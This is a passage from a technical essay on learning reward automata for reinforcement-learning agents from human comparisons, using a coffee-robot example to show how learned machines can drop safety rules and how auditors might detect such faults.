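[1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² / 0.10² ≈ 330

independent answers. Ten answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The usual correction is to multiply the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person.

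The results of Siu and colleagues imply a ρ of about 0.13. If each person gives ten answers, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.13 = 2.17, so each condition needs about 716 answers from 72 people. Testing fault finding alone would take about 575 people if every combination of size and layout had its own readers. Fewer people would be needed if each judged machines in several conditions. Comparing only the flat and split versions at 16 states would take about 145 people.

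The analysis also has to allow for these repeated answers. Shape of Code's *the empirical investigation of perspective based reading data analysis* (2015) does this with data from an experiment in which each person searched four documents for planted faults. It uses mixed-model regression, which accounts for differences between people, with one model for the faults they found and another for their false alarms. A test of automata should account for differences between machines in the same way, since one unusually obvious fault could otherwise distort the result for a whole condition.

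An organisation that only wants to know whether its auditors can check one particular automaton needs far fewer people. It could plant a fault in the automaton and ask 29 auditors, each working alone, to find it. If all 29 succeeded, it could be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar auditors would find that fault. The result would apply only to that fault, so the organisation would have to repeat the test with new auditors for each kind of fault it worries about.

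#### What an approval is worth

The results also make it possible to calculate how much an auditor's approval should reassure us. Let f be the chance that a machine is faulty before anyone reads it, h the share of faulty machines that the auditor rejects, and a the share of correct machines that the auditor rejects by mistake. After an approval, the chance that the machine is faulty is

f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + (1 − f)(1 − a)].

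Suppose one learned machine in ten is faulty, and the auditor rejects half of the faulty machines and a fifth of the correct ones. The chance that an approved machine is faulty is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.72), or about 6.5%, compared with 10% before the audit. If the auditor rejected 95% of the faulty machines and still a fifth of the correct ones, that chance would fall to about 0.7%.

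## Finding out how many automata fit the same comparisons

The value of an auditor's approval depends partly on how likely the learner was to return a faulty machine in the first place. This can be very likely, because the auditor sees one diagram while the same comparisons may fit thousands of others. Several automata can fit the same data for any of these reasons:

- Their machine states have different names, but everything else is the same.
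- The comparisons show which outputs are higher, but not by how much.
- Nobody compared the traces on which the automata differ.
- The environment can't produce those traces.
- The automata give different rewards, but an agent trained on either of them behaves in the same way.

Different names are always harmless. Whether the rest matters depends on the task and on where the robot will work.

### The count for the coffee robot

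Suppose the coffee robot's owner has compared many recorded runs, none of which includes a wet floor. These comparisons determine what the automaton does on every label without w. We also tell the learner that "done" and "failed" are final, and that a trace's output is 1 if it has reached "done" and 0 otherwise.

Of the 32 entries in the table, 16 belong to the two final states and eight more are for dry labels. The other eight are free. They give the machine's next state from "no coffee" and from "has coffee" on each of the four wet labels. Each can lead to any of the four states, so 4⁸ = 65,536 automata fit the comparisons.

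No two of the 65,536 automata behave alike. Suppose one automaton goes from "no coffee" to "failed" on {w}, and another stays in "no coffee". On the trace {w}, {c}, {o}, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. We can construct a trace like this for any two of the automata because dry labels are enough to reach both unfinished states and to tell all four states apart.

Exactly one of these automata fails the robot on every wet-floor step before delivery. Half of them reward the trace {c}, {w}, {o}, in which the robot carries its coffee across a puddle. They also include the altered coffee machine, which rewards deliveries to a wet office and has two of the eight entries wrong.

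If the learner picked one of these automata at random, it would return a faulty machine 99.998% of the time. If an auditor then rejected 95% of faulty machines and 20% of correct ones, 99.98% of the machines they approved would still be faulty. Real learners don't pick at random, but their selection rules can make a faulty result even more likely. In 6,561 of the automata, no arrow leads to "failed", so that state can be removed. A learner that minimizes the number of states will return one of these and can't return the correct machine, which is one reason to question that rule.

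The count would be higher if we hadn't given the learner the final states. Twenty entries would then be free, allowing 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) different tables, although many would describe the same behaviour.

REMAP avoids this gap because it queries every label after every beginning in its table, including the wet ones. Hsiung and colleagues prove that once the table is complete, all the smallest automata that fit it have the same states and transitions and can differ only in their outputs. The risk is greater for methods that learn from existing comparisons, such as Rahmani and Fu's, because they can't request missing ones.

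### Outputs that comparisons can't determine

Comparisons alone can't determine an automaton's exact outputs. Hsiung and colleagues call two automata order-respecting equivalent if they rank every pair of traces the same way, including ties. Exact equivalence is stricter and requires the same output for every trace. REMAP achieves it only because the teacher supplies the true outputs of counterexamples.

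Suppose that we give the coffee robot three possible outputs, 1 for a delivery, 0 for an unfinished task and −1 for a failure. Another automaton is the same except that a failure has an output of −100. They are order-respecting equivalent, so no comparison between two traces can tell them apart. But if the only route to the office carries a 10% risk of slipping onto a wet floor, they lead to opposite behaviour:

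| Choice | Expected output if failure is −1 | Expected output if failure is −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the route | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |

With only two outputs, changing the numbers without changing their order can't change the robot's best behavior, because it only shifts or rescales them. The same is true if the robot's actions always have the same result and only the final output counts, since the robot can then choose the best outcome available. An auditor should therefore ask about the exact numbers when there are at least three outputs and the robot's actions have uncertain results.

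### Traces that the environment can't produce

Even unlimited data from one building can leave many automata that fit. In the coffee robot's training building, office floors are never wet. If the coffee machine also isn't in the office, the labels {c, o}, {o, w} and {c, o, w} never occur. Each of the two unfinished states has an entry for each of these labels, and each of those six entries could take any of four values. So 4⁶ = 4,096 automata would remain even if the owner compared every run possible in that building.

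Xu and colleagues found an example of this in a simulated self-driving task. The car had to stop for exactly one time step at intersections on ordinary roads, and drive straight through on priority roads. In a typical run, their program learned a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every label sequence that could occur. Their proof guarantees only that, in the long run, the learned machine gives the correct rewards for sequences the environment can produce.

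A complete automaton still needs an entry for every label, so the program has to fill the gaps. The faster version of Xu and colleagues' method sends every missing transition to a sink, a state the machine never leaves, and gives the transition a fixed but arbitrary output. Krug and Neider's program instead adds a loop with a reward of 0.

If none of the comparisons included a run over a wet floor, these two conventions would give the coffee robot different machines. A sink with an output of 0 would treat the wet floor as a failure, which happens to be correct. With loops instead, the robot could cross any puddle and still earn its reward. Both diagrams would look equally complete, so the auditor needs to know which arrows came from data and which from the program's default.

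### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two automata can also give different rewards for traces that do occur and still make the same behaviour best. If a dry route to the office exists and the robot never slips, its best plan is to take that route, whether the penalty for failure is 0, 1 or 100.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how much of a reward machine a program can recover from behaviour alone. The program is given an expert's policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation, but not the rewards or the machine states. The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it chooses better actions more often but takes every action some of the time. This reveals more than the behaviour of a perfect expert, which shows only which action is best.

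Since the machine state is hidden, they describe the expert's behaviour with a prefix tree policy. For every environment state s, and every label sequence τ that can lead there, it gives the probability of each action a. If the machine is in state u after τ, then

π_tree(a | s, τ) = π(a | s, u),

where π is the expert's own policy. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies have the same prefix tree policy. The program then works as follows:

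1. It finds pairs of label sequences after which the expert acts differently in the same environment state. These sequences must lead to different machine states.
2. A constraint solver looks for a transition table that keeps every such pair apart. It starts with one machine state and adds another whenever no table works.
3. The program finds rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a policy-equivalent machine from sequences of |S| × n² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and n is the maximum number of machine states. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side, each step combines one environment state with one state from each machine, so there are at most |S| × n² combinations. A longer sequence must repeat a combination, and we can cut out the loop between the repeats without changing where the sequence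 ends. So if the learned machine wrongly merges two histories, a pair of short sequences will also reveal the mistake. For a four-state machine on a 12 by 9 grid, the limit is 108 × 16 = 1,728 steps.

Much shorter sequences were enough in their examples. In one, a robot patrolled four rooms in order on a 4 by 4 grid. The limit was 256 steps, but with six-step sequences the solver found only six machines, all renamings of the true one. (If the start is fixed, the other three states can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways.) When they added a hallway between the rooms, the solver needed nine-step sequences because the robot took longer to reach each stage of the task.

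In another example, a robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. Success earned a reward of 1 on every later step, while passing through d earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, later actions didn't affect the reward, so the expert acted at random and its behaviour looked the same after success and failure. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four machine states, the solver found more than 1,000 consistent transition tables, but with three states it found only one machine, apart from renamings.

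The coffee robot's "done" and "failed" states can also be merged in a similar way. If the rewards are on the transitions, both states give a reward of 0 on every later step, so a three-state machine that combines them into one "finished" state gives exactly the same rewards. An auditor who looks for a separate failure state won't find one, and has to check the rewards on the transitions into "finished" instead.

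*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the published version of this work, extends the theory to a limited set of demonstrations, so the program no longer needs the expert's exact probabilities. It also adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

#### Choosing the most informative trajectories

Shehab and colleagues (2026) also removed the labelling function, so the program has to learn both the labels and the machine from raw trajectories. They let the program choose which trajectories to examine. It samples the machines that still fit and looks for two trajectories that lead to the same state in about half of them and to different states in the rest. If the expert acts differently after the two trajectories, the program can discard about half of the candidates.

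In one test, a robot had to carry goods between two places and avoid a danger zone. With trajectories of three steps, more than 150,000 candidate automata fit the expert's behaviour. The researchers kept 10,000 of these and checked up to 250 pairs of trajectories at each greater length. When the program used 100 candidates to choose the pairs, all 15 trials had eliminated everything except the 12 renamings of the correct automaton by the time the trajectories reached 12 steps. Randomly chosen pairs produced no useful restrictions even at 20 steps.

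In the patrol task, the program started with 1,152 candidates. With a sample of 200, about 97% of the trials had narrowed these to the 36 correct renamings within 13 steps, while random choice still left an average of 378 candidates. The program continues until only renamings are left, but Shehab and colleagues point out that it could stop once all the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent.

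### What would have to change for comparisons

These results are for demonstrations. To apply them to comparisons, we would need different evidence that two histories lead to different machine states. Suppose the owner prefers history A to history B when a particular ending is added to both. If the owner judges each full trace by its final output, A and B can't lead to the same state. If the owner rates the two traces equally good, A and B may still lead to different states, because another ending could separate them.

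The argument about cutting out loops still works with this evidence, but the automaton can be recovered only up to order-respecting equivalence. If every label can occur at every step, shorter traces are enough. By a standard result in automata theory, any two machines that behave differently and have at most n states each will differ on some trace of at most 2n − 2 steps. For four states that is six steps, so a complete ranking of all 299,593 traces of up to six steps would determine everything except the exact outputs. REMAP needed only 135 traces in the earlier example, but it also used equivalence queries.

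Coverage is harder to guarantee with recorded comparisons. The expert in Shehab and colleagues' work tries every action some of the time, so with enough data its behaviour covers every label sequence that can occur. But an owner who only has recordings of well-behaved robots may never see one cross a wet floor.

The even-split method for choosing trajectories would also work for comparisons. If the owner compares {w}, {o} with {c}, {o}, either answer removes half of the 65,536 automata. An uneven split can be better when we have a good idea of what the owner wants. For example, the trace {w}, {c}, {o} succeeds in three quarters of the automata, so if the owner calls it worse than {c}, {o}, only a quarter remain.

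### What people judge when they compare

All of this assumes that the learner interprets the owner's answers correctly. A preference model is an assumption about how people decide which of two trajectories is better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two such models. One assumes that people add up the rewards in each trajectory. The other assumes that people judge by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. If actions have certain results, then

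regret = V(start) − (rewards collected + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the agent could still earn from that point.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to. In one of their examples, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. But in both cases, winning is better than playing safe, which is better than losing, so people who compare outcomes give the same answers. People who judge by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it was lost, and the safe choice when the prize is 9.

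Comparing summed rewards also doesn't always show whether an agent should finish its task. If both trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't affect the comparison, but it can change what the agent should do. If the reward for each step towards a goal is −1, the agent should hurry. If we add 2 to every reward, each step has a reward of 1, and the agent should avoid the goal for as long as it can.

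Inconsistent answers can help with the gamble, because people are more likely to disagree when two trajectories have similar totals. Under the usual formula, people choose the better trajectory 73% of the time if its total is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2, so the rate of disagreement shows the size of the gap. This isn't practical for large gaps, because a gap of 9 produces about one wrong answer in 8,100 comparisons, and a gap of 11 about one in 60,000. REMAP can't use this information because it assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake.

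#### What carries over to automata

The negative results apply to reward automata, because a reward that depends only on the latest step is an automaton with one state. The positive result about regret covers rewards that depend on the current situation, which for an automaton includes the machine state. If we know the diagram, we can add the machine state to the situation and use the theorem to learn the rewards. But if we are still learning the diagram, we don't know which machine state a clip from the middle of a run starts in.

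A learner that assumes the wrong preference model can return a dangerous automaton even if the owner makes no mistakes. Suppose that the coffee robot has a dry route to the office, waiting costs nothing, and the owner judges by regret. A robot that hasn't started yet has lost nothing, because it can still deliver the coffee. The owner therefore ranks it level with a robot that has delivered, and ranks both above one that has crossed a wet floor. If the learner treats these answers as comparisons of final outputs, it returns this machine:

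| Machine state | Correct output | Learned output |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Has coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Done | 1 | 1 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who checked only the arrows would approve this automaton because they are all correct, but a robot trained on the learned outputs could earn full reward by standing still.

Short clips cause the opposite problem when people judge by summed reward. Suppose a robot carrying coffee waits for one time step in one clip and walks into a puddle in another. Both clips earn 0, so a learner can't tell from the comparison that the puddle has ruined the task. Someone judging by regret would prefer the clip where the robot waits.

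Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people who compared clips from a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted their answers better, and agents trained with the regret model tended to behave more as people wanted. The researchers also suspect that training and question design can influence which standard people use. One precaution is to ask people to compare runs that start in the same place and continue until the task ends. If each action's result is predictable, summed reward and regret then rank the runs the same way.

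### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should have the learner produce several consistent automata instead of one. A constraint solver can find them if the program forbids each solution after finding it and searches again. Shehab and colleagues listed their solutions this way. The program should number the machine states in a fixed order, such as the order in which a search from the start reaches them. Otherwise an eight-state machine could appear under 7! = 5,040 numberings, and the auditor might receive a long list of copies. Automata with one more state than the smallest are also worth requesting, because the extra state revealed the ambiguity in the block-stacking example.

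The auditor should then list the entries that no compared trace used, which a program can find by replaying the traces on the automaton and ticking each entry they use. Unticked entries are guesses, and the comparisons may not fully determine the ticked ones either. For example, if the owner says that {w} is no better than the empty trace, the entry for {w} gets a tick, but this shows only that the entry doesn't lead to "done". To rule out the other wrong answers, someone has to compare a trace that continues after the puddle.

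These gaps should be marked on the diagram, where a guard can easily hide them. The coffee robot's arrow from "no coffee" to "failed" has the guard w, which covers four labels. If the data include only {w}, three quarters of the entries behind that arrow are guesses. The auditor should split the arrow so that each part has the right mark. For comparisons made in the training building without any wet floors, the 16 entries in the two unfinished states would look like this:

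| Labels | Entries | Situation | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| {}, {c}, {o} | 6 | the owner's comparisons settle them | solid arrow |
| {w}, {c, w} | 4 | they can occur, but nobody compared them | dashed arrow |
| {c, o}, {o, w}, {c, o, w} | 6 | they can't occur in this building | dotted arrow |

Before training, the owner needs to settle where the dashed arrows lead, because the agent may try those steps. This can take only a few comparisons. For the eight wet entries in the original count, the owner could compare eight new traces, one per entry, with the successful trace {c}, {o}. Each new trace reaches its entry, takes the wet step and then continues with {c}, {o}. If the owner calls all eight worse, every wet entry must lead to "failed", and only one of the 65,536 automata is left.

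The auditor doesn't need to check the dotted arrows while the robot stays in the same building. Before it moves, the auditor should list the labels that can occur in the new place and check every dotted arrow they make possible. Of the 4,096 automata that behave identically in the training building, 1,024 immediately reward a robot that carries coffee into an office with a wet floor, and another 2,048 let it earn the reward later.

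Automata that are only policy-equivalent need the same check, because that equivalence holds for one environment. A new building may offer choices the old one didn't, such as a risky shortcut, and the size of a penalty can then start to matter. A new detector can have the same effect if it mistakes a shiny office floor for a wet one, because the machine then receives the label {o, w} on a dry floor and follows an arrow that no comparison tested.

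## Choosing between the smallest automaton and the clearest one

When thousands of automata fit the same comparisons, a learner needs a way to pick one. Most learners favour small automata, which take less compute to train on and seem easier to read. This preference can hurt an auditor, because a rule that no recorded run broke is among the first things a learner can drop to make the automaton smaller.

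### Why learners look for the fewest states

The simplest reason to prefer a small machine is that a learner needs a way to choose among machines that fit the data equally well. Hyde and Santos note that many machines can fit their data and that they want a simple, interpretable one. Their program starts with two states and adds another only if no machine of the current size fits. Among the machines that fit at that size, it chooses one with the fewest triggers that lead from one state to a different one.

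Fewer states also reduce the computation needed for training. In one algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, the agent learns a separate policy for each machine state. On a 12 by 9 grid with four possible moves, each extra state adds 108 × 4 = 432 values to estimate, although a single step of experience can update several states' values at once.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, also supports the preference for the smallest automaton. If we know the correct output for every possible trace, we can call two traces equivalent when every continuation gives the same output after both, as in REMAP's rule for sharing a state. The smallest correct machine then has exactly one state for each group of equivalent traces, and all correct machines of that size are identical except for the names of their states.

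If two traces end in the same state of a correct machine, every continuation has the same result after both, so the traces are equivalent. A correct machine therefore needs at least one state per group of equivalent traces. With only that many states, each state stands for one whole group, which determines where every arrow leads.

When the automaton outputs a verdict on the whole trace, the coffee robot's traces fall into four groups: "no coffee", "has coffee", "done" and "failed". With complete information, the learner has no choice to make, and the smallest machine is the right one.

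### Why the smallest machine stops being unique

With incomplete data, we can only check whether two traces are compatible, meaning that no recorded continuation distinguishes them. Compatibility is weaker than equivalence, because a trace can be compatible with two others that are incompatible with each other.

Suppose the data cover every run on dry floors, plus the single trace {w} with an output of 0. Then {w} is compatible with both the empty trace and {c}, which are incompatible with each other because adding {o} earns the reward only after {c}. The learner can therefore put {w} in "no coffee" or "has coffee", and the automaton has three states either way. If it chooses "has coffee", stepping in a puddle counts as fetching coffee, and the trace {w}, {o} earns the reward.

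Adding the trace {w}, {c}, {o} with output 0 rules out all three existing states, so the machine needs a fourth. But the fourth doesn't have to be a failure state. In one machine that fits the traces, a robot that has touched water only has to visit the coffee machine twice, because the first visit takes it back to "no coffee".

Finding a smallest automaton is also computationally hard. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given set of accepted and rejected traces. Rahmani and Fu have a similar result for comparisons.

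ISA, the method presented in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021), looks for the fewest states that fit every trace. In CraftWorld it learned three-state machines in about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and a six-state machine in about a minute. It averaged 2,140 and 2,990 seconds on two tasks that need seven states, and 6,179 seconds on a task that needs eight. These averages exclude runs that hit the time limit, including nine of the 20 runs on the eight-state task. In their later paper on hierarchies, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call poor scaling a common problem among methods that learn minimal reward machines. An auditor should therefore ask whether the program established that no smaller machine fits or just stopped searching.

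### What a smaller machine can leave out

If the coffee robot's data contain no wet floors, the smallest machine has three states and no failure state. A learner that also prefers short guards will label the arrow to "has coffee" with c and the arrow to "done" with o.

| | Correct machine | Smallest machine without wet-floor data |
|---|---|---|
| States | 4 | 3 |
| Arrows | 4 | 2 |
| Literals | 6 | 2 |
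| Output for {c}, {w}, {o} | 0 | 1 |

Both arrows on the smaller diagram belong to the task, so an auditor who checks each arrow will find nothing wrong. The diagram omits the safety rule, but the auditor can notice this only if they already have the rule in mind.

ISA's search leaves out the failure state by design when no trace has hit a dead end. Each trace has a label showing whether it reached the goal, hit a dead end or did neither, and dead-end traces must finish in a rejecting state. If there are no dead-end traces, the program omits the rejecting state to save time, so the diagram can't contain a failure state, however many other states the program adds.

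The smallest machine can also leave out steps of the task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues draw an office layout in which the agent can't reach the office without passing the coffee machine. The smallest machine has a single arrow, with the guard "office", and no step for coffee. In another of their examples, a proposition g is true exactly when the agent has achieved the goal. The smallest machine has one arrow, with the guard g. It gives the right reward on every run, but a reader learns nothing about the task from it.

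These are cases of the overgeneralisation they warn about. Their main remedy was to learn from 50 random layouts at once, which helps only with situations that occur in at least one of them. In the first ten layouts of one set, the coffee machine and the office never shared a square, so no trace from those layouts required an arrow for that case. They also suggest giving the learner impossible traces, such as {g} with nothing before it, as examples to reject, but the program would first have to work out which traces are impossible.

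#### States that don't match a person's categories

Even with complete data, the smallest automaton can merge states that mean opposite things to a person, because the theorem groups traces only by their future outputs. When the rewards are on the transitions, the coffee robot's "done" and "failed" merge into the single state "finished".

Two very different machines for the coffee robot therefore have three states. One includes the wet-floor rule but merges success with failure, while the other keeps "done" but has no wet-floor rule. An auditor who expects three states could be looking at either.

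A minimal machine can also split what a person would call one stage into separate states. In a task by Hyde and Santos, an agent cooks, eats and leaves. The reward for leaving equals the total earned so far, which is 0.9 if the agent cooked once and 1.6 if it cooked twice, so the machine has two states for an agent that has eaten. The split is correct, but a reader needs to know the rewards to understand it.

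#### Guards that carry the complexity

An automaton with few states can still have many arrows and literals. ISA's smallest machine for bringing coffee and mail to an office has four unfinished states with plain meanings: the agent has neither item, only coffee, only mail, or both. Excluding arrows to failure, it has nine arrows and 19 literals. Four of those arrows exist only because two or three of the coffee, mail and office locations might share a square.

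Many of the literals are negations that only stop two guards from holding at once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that negated literals usually aren't the important part of a subgoal, so ISA compares only the positive ones when it reuses what the agent has learned for a similar guard. For an auditor, though, a negation can be the most important part, as in the coffee robot's o ∧ ¬w.

Their own diagram for the coffee task shows the risk. Once the agent has coffee, it succeeds on "office" and fails on "decoration and not office", so an agent that breaks a decoration in the office still succeeds. The altered coffee machine has the same fault with wet floors. The diagram's fault does no harm in their grids, where a decoration never shares a square with anything else. But the safe version, which succeeds on "office and no decoration" and fails on "decoration", has the same number of states,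 arrows and literals, so a learner that minimises any of these has no basis for choosing it.

#### The opposite failure

A learner can also generalise too little. The extreme case is a prefix tree, which has a separate state for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace. For the coffee robot, a tree of all dry traces of up to three steps has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 states. It fits those traces perfectly but doesn't cover a fourth step. The oversized machines from state merging and DeepSynth are milder cases. The learner therefore needs some pressure towards small machines, but it matters exactly what it minimises.

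### How the objective changes the machine

| Learner | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| ISA | states, then the length of the rules, while fitting every trace |
| Hyde and Santos | states, then triggers between different states, while fitting every reward |
| Parac and colleagues | length of the rules plus penalties for traces the machine gets wrong |
| LRM | uncertainty about the next label, up to a fixed number of states |

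ISA and the method of Parac and colleagues both use ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Parac and colleagues use penalties to keep detector errors from making the automaton larger, but these penalties can also remove a safety rule.

Suppose the learner picks the machine with the lowest score, using a simplified score of one point per literal plus one point for each failed run that the machine gets wrong. The coffee robot has too many dry runs for the learner to ignore, and it has also failed a few times by touching a wet floor, equally often before fetching the coffee and while carrying it. The learner can leave out the wet-floor rule (two literals), include it in one of the two unfinished states (four literals) or include it in both (six literals).

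| Failures of each kind | No wet-floor rule | Rule in one state | Rule in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 |

With one failure of each kind, the scoring learner drops the rule and returns a three-state automaton. ISA has to fit every trace, so from the same data it returns a four-state automaton with the rule in both places. The scoring learner needs three failures of each kind before the automaton with the full rule scores higher than any other.

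Parac and colleagues point out that rare examples may look like noise and receive low penalties, so the learner may lose valid but rare behaviour. They therefore generate extra traces from the agent's current machine and add them to the data. This protects rules the machine already has but can't supply missing ones. Safety rules are especially vulnerable because failures are likely to be rare in recordings of a well-behaved robot.

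#### Predicting the next label

LRM, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, takes a different approach. For each step in the data, it adds

log |N(u, l)|

to the cost of a machine, where N(u, l) is the set of labels that ever follow label l in machine state u. A machine is good if its states narrow down what can happen next.

In the cookie task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in the red or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A one-state machine can give the right reward, because "ate a cookie" is one of the propositions. In that machine, six labels can follow "in the hallway": the hallway again, the button room, and each of the other two rooms with or without a cookie. Each step from the hallway therefore adds log 6, or about 1.79, to the total that LRM minimises. A four-state machine has separate states for no cookie, a cookie in the red room, a cookie in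 the blue room, and a cookie whose room the agent doesn't yet know. In the first three states, only four labels can follow "in the hallway", so the step adds log 4, or about 1.39. A learner that minimises the number of states picks the one-state machine, while LRM picks the four-state machine.

Which automaton is clearer depends on what the reader wants to know. The single state is better for auditing the reward because it shows at once that each cookie earns 1. The other three states describe the world, which helps the agent and would help a person predict what the agent will do.

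For the coffee robot, LRM's objective would be a poor choice. Suppose a run continues after the robot touches a wet floor. A crossing much earlier in the run doesn't help predict the next label, so adding a failure state wouldn't improve the objective, even if the data were full of failures. The objective doesn't include the rewards either. Toro Icarte and colleagues fill them in afterwards with averages from the data. If a fifth of the robot's deliveries followed a wet-floor crossing and received no reward, the delivery arrow could have a reward of 0.8. An auditor who sees such an odd fraction should check whether the state mixes histories that deserve different rewards.

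### Restrictions that shape the diagram

Learners also restrict which machines they consider, mainly to save time. Some of these restrictions are harmless. For example, ISA's symmetry breaking numbers states in the order a search from the start reaches them, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that each diagram then has only one numbering.

Other restrictions change what the machine can express. Like Hyde and Santos's method, ISA rules out cycles in its main experiments. It also allows only one arrow from any state to any other, and a guard can't contain "or". If the building had two coffee machines, a and b, the learner would need separate states for "coffee from a" and "coffee from b", although nothing later depends on the difference. If wet floors and broken glass should each end the task, the learner couldn't express this at all, because it would need two arrows from the same state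 to the rejecting state. The smallest machine under these limits isn't necessarily the smallest in the theorem's sense.

ISA also shortens the traces by deleting empty labels and immediate repeats. This cut the average learning time for the coffee-and-mail task from 9,315 seconds to 19. But because {w}, {w} becomes {w}, the learner could never find a rule that allows one step on a wet floor but not two.

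Supplying only the relevant propositions also cut learning time from 163 seconds to nine for the task of visiting four places in order. The researchers knew the task and kept the decorations in the list of propositions. Someone who dropped w because it never appeared in the traces would make the safety rule impossible to learn from any later data.

### What an objective for readers would include

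A learner could keep the advantages of minimality and still respect distinctions that matter to people, for example by giving every trace a tag, such as "unfinished", "succeeded" or "failed", as well as an output. Two traces would share a state only if their outputs and tags agree under every continuation. The Myhill–Nerode theorem still applies, so complete data lead to a unique smallest machine. For the coffee robot with rewards on the transitions, that machine has four states instead of three, because "done" and "failed" are now separate states.

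ISA's marks for goals and dead ends already work like such tags. They require a few failures in the data. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues needed an average of three dead-end traces for the coffee task, nine for coffee and mail, and 15 for visiting four places in order. An owner could also write these traces by hand, so no robot would have to fail. For the coffee robot, two traces marked as failures, {w} alone and {c} followed by {w}, would put the wet-floor rule into both unfinished states.

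Each state should also have one meaning. A person can test this by writing a sentence about the state and checking that it is true of every trace that ends there. REMAP's second proposal for the coffee robot fails this test, because after {c}, {w} the machine is in "no coffee" although the robot is still holding its coffee. This suggests that the machine has merged two situations it should keep apart. Testing every state would take a person some time, but a program could help by listing a few short traces for each one.

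Guards should be short, but length alone can't determine which of two guards gets a negation. The owner could settle this by listing the propositions that must never be true, and the learner would give those propositions priority wherever the data leave a choice. If w were on the list, the arrow to "failed" would have the guard w, and the arrow to "done" would have o ∧ ¬w. ISA already forbids guards made up entirely of negations, which may help readers because every arrow then depends on something that happened. However, this rule also excludes conditions such as "the robot has no signal".

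Making an automaton small can conflict with making it clear. An explicit failure state adds 80 arrows to the machine for four deliveries. A single arrow from a composite state could replace them, but it isn't clear that this would help readers.

Existing learners already include some of what an objective designed for readers would include, but mostly for other reasons. ISA's rejecting state records how an episode ended, and its limits on guards speed up the search. Hyde and Santos give interpretability as a reason for minimising, but their experiments measured rewards, machine sizes and solving times. We could test whether a tagged machine with named states is worth its extra size by planting the same faults in that version and the smallest one, giving each version to a different group of auditors, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

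## Judging which dangerous errors a reader can see

An experiment with planted faults measures only how well people find faults that a diagram can contain. Some dangerous errors lie elsewhere, for example in the detector that supplies the labels, and even an expert can't find those by studying the diagram. To separate the two kinds of error, we can imagine a perfect reader who follows every arrow correctly and never miscalculates a reward, but has only the owner's written instruction and the diagram.

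| Where the error is | Example | Could a perfect reader find it? | What else the reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagram | The robot earns its reward in a wet office | Yes | Nothing |
| On the diagram | The robot can collect a bonus again and again | The loop, but not whether it pays to use it | The discount factor and the length of each route |
| On the diagram | The penalty for a wet floor is too small | The number, but not whether it is wrong | The risk that the owner accepts |
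| Missing from the diagram | There is no failure state | Yes, if the instruction mentions wet floors | Nothing |
| Missing from the diagram | Nobody defined a proposition for bumping into people | No | A list of possible harms from another source |
| Behind the diagram | The detector misses puddles on dark tiles | No | The detector's error rates in that building |
| Before the diagram | The owner judged recordings that didn't show the office floor | Only if the result contradicts the instruction | The recordings and a fresh judgement |

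### Wrong arrows and wrong numbers

The altered coffee machine has a wrong transition that rewards a robot for carrying coffee into an office with a wet floor. The instruction says never to cross a wet floor, so a reader who checked all 32 entries without error would find the two that contradict it. In practice, readers may miss them, since people tend to approve specifications that allow the behaviour they have in mind.

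A reader can see a reward of the wrong size just as easily, but the instruction rarely states the right size. The original reward machine for the coffee task gives the same reward for failing as for never moving, so a robot whose only route to the office is probably wet loses no reward by trying it.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, describe a way to check such numbers. They calculate the level of risk at which a gamble and a safe alternative have the same expected reward, and compare it with the risk that people would accept. Suppose that the coffee robot earns 1 for a delivery, 0 for staying still and −x for touching a wet floor. If the risk of failure is q, an attempt is worth (1 − q) − qx, which is 0 when

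q = 1 / (1 + x).

If a delivery earns 1 and a failure carries a penalty of 1, the robot should accept any risk of failure below 50%. With a penalty of 9, the limit is 10%. An owner who would tolerate one failure in 1,000 attempts needs a penalty of 999, which may look absurd on a diagram next to a delivery reward of 1.

### A loop that pays repeatedly

Suppose that the robot sometimes spills its coffee, and that it learns slowly because it rarely reaches the office by chance. The designer adds a proposition s, "the cup has spilled", and an early reward for fetching coffee. Each arrow makes sense by itself:

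| Arrow | Reward | Why it looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|
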